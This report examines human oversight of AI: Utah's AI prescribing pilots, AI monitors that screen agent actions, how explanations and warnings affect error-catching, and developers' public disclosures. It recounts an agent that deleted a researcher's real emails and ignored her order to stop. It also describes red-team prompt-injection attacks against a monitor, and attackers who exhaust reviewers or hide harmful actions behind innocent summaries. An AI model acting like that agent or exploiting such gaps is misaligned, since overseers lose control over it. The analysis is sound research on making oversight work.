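An organisation can start by having people approve every decision an AI makes, then reduce review as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards each day. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample.

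The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes different rules, which may be the general model for such pilots rather than Nolla's exact terms. Two physicians must independently approve each early prescription. A pilot can advance only after physicians and the AI have agreed at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, with no patient accepted who should have been excluded. Later reviews sample at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Full review resumes after a severe adverse event.

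How much should a clean record reassure the state? Suppose the true rate of harmful prescriptions is p. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

| Cases reviewed, no errors found | True error rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
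| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At an error rate of 0.6%, a service that issued 100,000 prescriptions a year would get 600 wrong. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, the true rate could be about 5% after 100 clean reviews and 1% after 500. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, so strictly speaking, the count of clean reviews restarts after each update.

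An AI's recommendation can also be wrong when a physician agrees with it. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic handles renewals of existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The 97% figure reflects a lenient test, since one approval was enough. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review.

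According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it means agreement is an imprecise measure of safety, because if two good doctors agree on only 91% of cases, either would miss a 95% agreement target when judged against the other.

Small early stages also let some weak systems through. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that an AI from Legion Health must reach more than 98% agreement with reviewers on 250 cases before it can act alone, then 99% on the next 1,000. If reviewers would agree with it only 97% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a one in eight chance of passing the 250-case stage. It would have practically no chance of passing the longer stage, but reviewers check those cases only after the prescriptions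 have gone out.

Once a pilot moves to checking only a sample of prescriptions, reviewers don't see most individual errors. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are faulty, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is good enough for a fault that keeps recurring and does little lasting damage. Acne creams are a sensible place to try it, because a patient with a bad reaction can usually stop using the cream, and the AI can't prescribe pills or treat severe cases. Sampling would be a poor way to supervise bank transfers that nobody can reverse.

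### What an overseer needs

Faas and colleagues summarise four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. To have the power to intervene in a fast system, the overseer needs enough time, the authority to act and a working stop or undo mechanism.

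That mechanism can fail even if the overseer does everything right. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Human overseers can also lack the authority to stop a system. Fierce Healthcare reports that in April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it said it had learned about only after the launch. But the board had to ask another part of the state government to suspend it, and that body let the pilot continue and later set up a joint working group with the board.

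A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that oversight can fail even when the overseer has working controls and the authority to use them. An Uber test car was driving itself at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. A single operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash.

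The operator had the authority to take over at any moment, and the brakes and steering worked. The bigger problem was that the operator lacked information. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and gave the operator no sign of this. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay that Uber had built in partly to avoid braking for false alarms. The warning sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

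The operator could have seen Herzberg without the warning but was looking at a phone. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the recordings of operators at work, which might have revealed the inattention. The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and the company's poor management of that risk as a contributing factor.

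### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator takes the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

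The Tempe case is an imperfect example, because the operator could have braked. The argument is stronger when an approver has three seconds per action, or sees a command on the screen but not its effect. An organisation that sets up such a job can expect the approver to miss things, and will have someone to blame when that happens.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Ben Green's argument that oversight policies make this worse by letting public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. On this view, the promise of a human check helps a bad system get approved. Green's argument is a stronger reason to demand evidence that a check works than to remove people from systems where they catch errors.

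Utah's pilots show how hard it is to assign responsibility fairly. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, every prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, including those no physician sees beforehand. The state also requires the companies to carry insurance against harm to patients and bars them from broadly disclaiming liability, so the physician shouldn't be the only one to answer for a mistake. Still, a physician whose licence covers thousands of prescriptions they haven't seen needs the power to halt them.

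### Choosing what people review

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones. One person could spend five minutes reviewing each of those in under seven hours, which is less time than spending three seconds on every action. The weak point of this approach is the sorting, which Anthropic did using Claude. An irreversible action mislabeled as reversible would go ahead without review.

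Agents can also ask for help when they are unsure, though an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes a purpose, which users can compare with what they wanted, while a single command may mean little to them. Many rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety concerns. Approving a plan also gives no protection if the agent later departs from it.

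*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms are moving towards plan review and flags for irreversible actions. It also describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers who wear reviewers down with requests or hide a harmful action behind an innocent-looking summary. Limiting the number of requests is therefore partly a security measure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that referring more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe.

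An AI monitor can choose which actions a person sees. Suppose 10,000 daily actions include 20 harmful ones. A reviewer who rushes through all of them and catches 10% of the harmful ones stops two. If a monitor instead passes on 200 actions, including 16 of the harmful ones, the reviewer never sees the other four but has over two minutes for each action. If the reviewer now catches 75% of the 16, they stop 12.

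The evidence on how well monitors perform is mixed. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same test, so this result isn't enough to judge it. In Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer let through about 46% of the excessive actions, which was no better than people approving each one. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks, since a destructive command looks dangerous to anyone, while recognising that an assistant has overstepped requires knowing what the user wanted.

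In Anthropic's test, human review after the automated monitor caught few of the dangerous commands it missed. Testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the monitor missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, much as voting among models helps less when they all find the same cases hard. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. That is reasonable, because a developer reviewing one important change can give it more attention than a tester can give the fiftieth request of a session.

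A test that finds no failures in a monitor should be interpreted as cautiously as a clean record of prescriptions. Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack its models with hidden instructions while the automated check was running, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be about 0.4%. But the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and if the repeats added no information, the rate could be about 4%.

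Someone also has to check what the monitor lets through. In the example with 20 harmful actions, a random sample of 100 unflagged actions a day would include one of the four missed ones about once every 25 days. Even if the monitor broke down and flagged nothing, the sample would include a harmful action only about every five or six days. Seeded test errors, like those used for human reviewers, could reveal the breakdown the same day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends giving human reviewers who miss such errors a break, a change of task or retraining. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit when the AI's work is approved, which rules out most developers approving their own agents.

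## Explanations and warnings shown to users

A reviewer with two minutes to judge a flagged action still needs a way to tell whether the AI is right. Developers try to help by showing information beside the output, such as the AI's reasons, a confidence score, a warning or links to sources. This information prevents an error only if the user sees it, understands it, can use it to check the output, and then acts differently.

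An explanation or warning can fail at any of four steps. Users may never open a link. They may misunderstand a display, such as highlighting on uncertain words. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) notes that such highlighting shows uncertainty about individual words, not about the meaning. Users may also understand a reason but have no way to test it, or find a problem and follow the AI anyway. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the information prevents only about 41% of the errors it could have prevented (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

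Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI. Few measured whether people had become sceptical or checked anything, so most experiments can't show which of these steps failed.

### A clue that clinicians missed

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

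Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73%. Six cases came with AI predictions, three of them from systematically biased models, which make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each AI prediction and 231 to see only the prediction.

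| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations were images that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the marks fell on areas unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and disregard the prediction, but they mostly did not. In 1,000 diagnoses, the biased models would add about 113 errors without explanations and 91 with them. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes this reduction as not significant, and even if it were real, about four fifths of the added errors would remain.

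The study was a web survey with younger than average participants, so clinicians on a ward might behave differently. It also doesn't show whether the participants overlooked the marks, didn't know what the marks meant, or saw the problem and explained it away.

Image explanations don't seem to add much to a sound model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

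### Why reasons persuade people of wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested written explanations on 308 American adults. Each participant saw a fictional AI's answers to eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and then answered the questions themselves. The AI was wrong half the time. The researchers varied what came with its answers.

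| Shown with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. People who don't know a subject tend to judge an explanation by how fluent it is, and language models write fluently about false claims too. When the AI gave no links, participants rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 out of 7 and for wrong answers at 5.51. Explanations also made people less curious; when the AI was right, 71% wanted to ask a follow-up question after an answer alone, but only 28% did after an explanation.

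An explanation like this works much like a firmer recommendation. Based on the figures in the table, adding one to a bare answer raises overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 30% of the time. But it makes people worse at catching the AI's errors, which is the job an organisation wants a reviewer to do.

A test that includes only correct advice will make any persuasive explanation look good. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this weakness, which is reported in its discussion of limitations.

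Persuasive explanations don't always improve users' decisions, either. EndoAI (2026) reports a trial in which 111 junior medical students saw misleading AI explanations, correct ones or no explanations. The misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it.

Some bad explanations contradict themselves, which can help people spot the error. In the Brazil question, the AI answered "yes" but put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is only half. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so contradictions are a weak safeguard.

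### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answers are often making a reasonable choice about effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will do neither. An explanation that makes checking much easier should change that choice.

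Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and for half the participants it also highlighted its route. Wrong routes passed through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the line. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone, it reduced wrong acceptances. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, so the results only partly confirmed their predictions. In further experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to follow or correct answers paid more.

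Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They listed 29 earlier results. In all five where the explanation allowed checking, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people shown only the prediction and a confidence score. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations were checkable, so the fit is less impressive than it looks, but the theory does explain both the failures and the successes.

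It also explains why users can check an answer more easily with a link to its source than with a highlighted image region. A patch of colour on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model's output, but the clinician still has to do the original task of reading the X-ray to find out whether pneumonia is there. If a chatbot quotes a refund policy and links to the right paragraph, a customer can compare the two in seconds.

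Format alone doesn't determine whether an explanation helps users spot an AI's mistakes. The highlighted route through the maze helped because a wrong route visibly crossed a wall. Checking a link to a 40-page document may take more effort than most people will make, and a model can cite a page that doesn't support its claim. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the links were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The links may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may be more likely to click.

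### Passages compared with explanations

Showing the relevant text beside the answer means users don't have to click to see it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from news articles about wildlife research. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The first two rows below are calculated from the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates. The last row also uses its average times, which cover only correct judgements.

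| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Minutes per wrong answer caught | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

People worked fastest with the explanation, but they missed so many errors that each one they caught took as long as it did with the full article. Overall accuracy did not reflect this, as the differences between the three groups (86%, 83% and 81%) were not statistically significant.

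The best display depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI gets only 10% of answers wrong and the rates in the table stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, people shown paragraphs would miss 19 errors and reject 143 correct answers. People shown explanations would miss 60 errors and reject only 17 correct answers, making far fewer mistakes in total. Paragraphs would still be better if a missed error did more than about three times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer.

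In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test at Google DeepMind, in which paid raters judged whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate, with help from a second AI that searched the web. The key results cover 280 sentences on which this assistant had low confidence. When its verdict was right, showing raters only its search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy didn't change significantly. Also showing its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when it was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

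Once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than they were working alone. An organisation that tests a display on new staff may need to test it again a few months later.

### Confidence scores, warnings and notices

Confidence scores can mislead users even when they are fairly well calibrated, meaning that they tend to be lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues tested an assistant with such scores. When the assistant was wrong, showing raters its verdict with a confidence score significantly misled them, while showing the verdict alone did not.

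The same scores were more useful for deciding whether the AI or people should judge each sentence. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise took a majority vote among people. Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the evidence. The highest figure represents about 70 fewer errors than the AI made alone, although choosing the cutoff on the same sentences probably overstates the improvement slightly. The result supports the earlier suggestion that the hospital's nurses should review only doubtful forecasts.

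General warnings are easy to add, but the evidence for them is weak. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, followed by advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. The students changed 15.9% of diagnoses with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. The title goes further than the data, because the students took so little advice that a warning could hardly have reduced it further, and the margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. The trial also doesn't measure errors, since both diagnoses fitted each case.

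Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer two law-school reasoning questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, before and after seeing AI advice. They compared plain advice with advice that carried a disclaimer, advice with uncertain words highlighted, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. The three modified versions generally made people reject good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the reasoning questions. Because there were only two of those questions, this result is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

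Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people who were told where an AI tends to fail became better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task. Such a warning helps users focus on the outputs most worth checking, whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every output. However, the developer has to know where the system fails to write one.

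Some developers have dropped the general warning. EMARKETER reports a study that found disclaimers in 26% of AI answers to medical questions in 2022, but in only 1% in 2025.

A notice that AI is in use is a different kind of message, because it tells users the source of an output but not how reliable it is. The EU AI Act requires such notices in some situations, but no experiment seems to have isolated their effect on errors. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. In the physician experiment described earlier, labelling wrong advice as an AI's instead of a human expert's also made little difference. A notice may still matter for other reasons, such as letting a patient ask for a human doctor.

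### Fewer errors or only more trust

Many studies of explanations measure only what users think of them. Only eight studies in the medical imaging review had a low risk of bias. In one, 97 clinicians said heat maps were understandable and trustworthy. In another, 118 people without medical expertise preferred explanations showing how an image would have to change for the AI to change its answer. Neither result shows that the explanations would reduce mistakes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checking facts overwhelmingly named evidence as the most useful information. Their answers are consistent with the accuracy results above, but they are still opinions.

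Users who trust an AI more can be worse at catching errors. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the group given AI explanations trusted the AI most and caught the fewest errors.

| Information | Measured effect on errors | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | People catch fewer AI errors; total errors may fall if the AI is usually right | More confidence and trust |
| Heat map | No significant benefit in the two medical experiments | Clinicians rate it highly |
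| Source links or passages | People catch more AI errors in some tests; no gain for practised raters | Links raise confidence |
| Confidence score with a verdict | More errors when the AI is wrong | Not established |
| General warning | Better use of advice on one of two tasks | More scepticism in some studies |
| Warning about specific weaknesses | Better error detection in three kinds of task | Not established |
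| Notice of AI use | No direct test | Not established |

### Explanations that don't match how the model worked

Many explanations are unfaithful, meaning that they don't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In the experiments on written explanations, researchers fixed the answers first and then asked a language model to justify them, so the results show how easily people accept unfaithful explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had instructed that AI to explain why the answer was appropriate. It still sometimes generated objections to a wrong answer. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might have helped people more.

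Many people interviewed for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* believed that ChatGPT's stated reasons roughly described how it had reached its answer, especially when it listed steps or sources. Users cannot reliably check this without access to the model's internal workings.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it is largely irrelevant whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A route through a maze is correct if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, however the AI found it. A faithful account of which words or pixels influenced a model may still give the user no way to check its answer.

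Faithfulness matters more for predicting how a model will behave on new cases. Suppose the hospital's bed-forecasting screen lists age and urgency as the reasons for a forecast, but the model relies mainly on which clinic's computer sent the record. The forecasts may be accurate until the clinic replaces its computers, and nobody reading the reasons would expect the failure. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates the test of whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do from the test of whether it helps them judge if a given answer is correct. Engineers could start on the first test by changing a listed factor, such as the patient's urgency score, and seeing whether the forecast changes. For the second, the hospital would have to show staff wrong forecasts and count how many they catch.

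## Public disclosure by AI developers and deployers

An explanation shown to a hospital bed manager alongside a forecast can affect only how the manager uses that forecast. Public disclosure informs people outside that decision, who may be able to get the whole system changed or withdrawn.

### Four routes to lower risk

Suppose the hospital publishes how well its bed-forecasting model performs. An outside researcher might find a fault that the hospital's staff missed. Another hospital might decide not to buy the model. A regulator could compare the results with a legal standard and order a change. The hospital might also improve the model before publishing, because its managers know that other people will examine the results.

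Each route needs accurate information and someone able to act on it. If the hospital published only the model's overall accuracy, outsiders could not tell how often it missed patients who needed a bed. A regulator could act on the miss rate if the hospital published that too, but a patient arriving by ambulance could not.

### What the largest developers disclose

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, mostly from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately, and the companies could then challenge the results.

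The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Companies disclosed much more about what their models can do than about their risks:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| How it protects the model from theft | 8 |
| Results, at release, of risk tests done before release | 4 |
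| Measurements of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Four companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, reported risk tests at release. The other nine may have run tests without publishing adequate results in time. Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason for the imbalance between capability and risk reporting is that good capability scores attract customers, while risk results may attract lawsuits.

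A company can score high for openness even if its model is unsafe, because it earns the point for risk tests whether the results are good or bad. On some questions, it can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it.

The scores are some evidence that customers can influence companies. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask questions, and it has staff who can understand the answers. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and with so few companies the difference may have other causes.

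The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall comes from changes in the index rather than from companies becoming less open. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same in 2025, and some of the revised ones are stricter. The list of companies also changed. Among the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell by about six points, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22.

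Individual answers are better evidence of a decline because they don't depend on the scoring. In 2024, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 that listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted, but no such report for Llama 4.

*MÖVE* (2026), a newer set of tests of language models for the German public sector, used different questions and produced higher scores. It scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the documentation rules in the EU AI Act, and the average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. The top model, Apertus 70B, scored 38, and its Swiss developers had designed it with the Act in mind. This suggests that developers can meet detailed documentation rules if they plan for them, but it doesn't show that the rules would make a reluctant company comply.

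### What safety frameworks promise

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which describe how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release and what they will do if it is. Publishing these commitments could make developers behave better, but only if the commitments are specific enough for outsiders to tell when a developer has broken them.

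Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for a young field, since those industries have had decades to learn from accidents. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the difficulty of the standard explains only part of the low scores.

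All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also said that they "may consider" major steps, such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". This wording makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company broke a commitment. Employees may also find it hard to check whether their company kept its commitments, since seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

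Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written frameworks and did not assess their practices. A company may run careful tests despite having a vague framework, or ignore a precise one.

### Changes that companies did not point out

Companies can also rewrite their commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of successive public versions of the twelve frameworks, one commitment at a time. A change counted as material if it affected what a commitment covered, when it applied, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what had to happen next. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each material change and its direction.

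Eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes, came with an account of the changes. The accounts clearly identified 140 of them (36%) and did not mention 118 (30%). They mentioned the other 134 (34%) only vaguely, for example by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without saying which ones. The share of "silent" changes is therefore 30%, or 64% if the vaguely mentioned changes are included.

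Those figures leave out the worst and the best practice. xAI made 88 material changes over four revisions and published no account of any of them. Including those changes would raise the higher figure from 64% to 71%. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every change for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Its account of that revision did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

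Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so those 230 changes were slightly less than half of all the material changes. A simple count can't show whether the additions made up for the losses.

Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, deleted the example "2x" from its threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, but said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the changes, since the people who write changelogs may just describe the improvements they worked on.

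The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, helped with the coding. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two more Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their coding gave 52% and 55% for the higher rate, compared with 58% from Zhu's coding of the same sample. They also found mostly weakenings, so the general pattern looks more reliable than any single figure.

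California requires large developers to publish a changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of every changed commitment, so a company can comply with a general summary. Zhu recommends requiring the full list. A marked-up copy of the framework would meet that requirement, and software can produce one in seconds, though readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

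### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required disclosure about software that helps decide whom to hire or promote since July 2023, long enough for researchers and auditors to check who complies. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, an employer may use such software only if it was audited for bias within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates or employees. The auditor must be independent and check for race and gender bias.

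For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3%) had posted the notice.

The compliance rate can't be calculated from these percentages, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers. The share that published the required audit would be below 5% if all of them did, and 45% if only 40 did. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Outsiders can't tell an employer that decided it was exempt from one that ignored the law, because neither posts an audit.

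An employer that expects an embarrassing audit result could also use this discretion to conclude that its software isn't covered. The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The city's consumer and worker protection agency enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

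Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this law. A candidate who doesn't know that software screened their application has no reason to complain, so an employer that doesn't post a notice also reduces the chance that anyone will report the violation.

The agency has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt describe in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 the agency had more money and staff and was enforcing the city's rules in general more aggressively, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Repeating the count of employers' postings would be an easy way to find out whether disclosure has improved.

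Even full compliance might not make hiring fairer, because this law doesn't require employers to act when an audit finds a large gap between groups. The rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process, including the people who act on the software's scores.

### Three gaps between disclosure and protection

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that disclosure policies often rest on three fallacies. They wrote about training data, but New York's law has the same weaknesses.

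The first fallacy is to assume that the information a policy requires will serve the policy's purpose. Shen and colleagues call the mismatch between the two the specification gap. California, for example, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book learns little from a summary that lists "books" as a source, and needs a way to search the data for that title.

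Regulators struggle to enforce the accuracy of the disclosures that companies must make. Testing the finished model often can't show whether a summary of its training data is accurate, because a model can learn from a book without ever reproducing it. A regulator may need access to the data, or a complaint from a worker or supplier who knows that the summary is false. New York's agency had an easier task, since it could look for missing notices on public websites, but it still missed most of the possible violations that the state's auditors found.

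Finally, a company can publish accurate information without anyone changing what they do, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. The public may not understand a long disclosure, and the company may treat publication as the end of its obligations. An example is a New York employer that posts a poor audit and keeps using the software.

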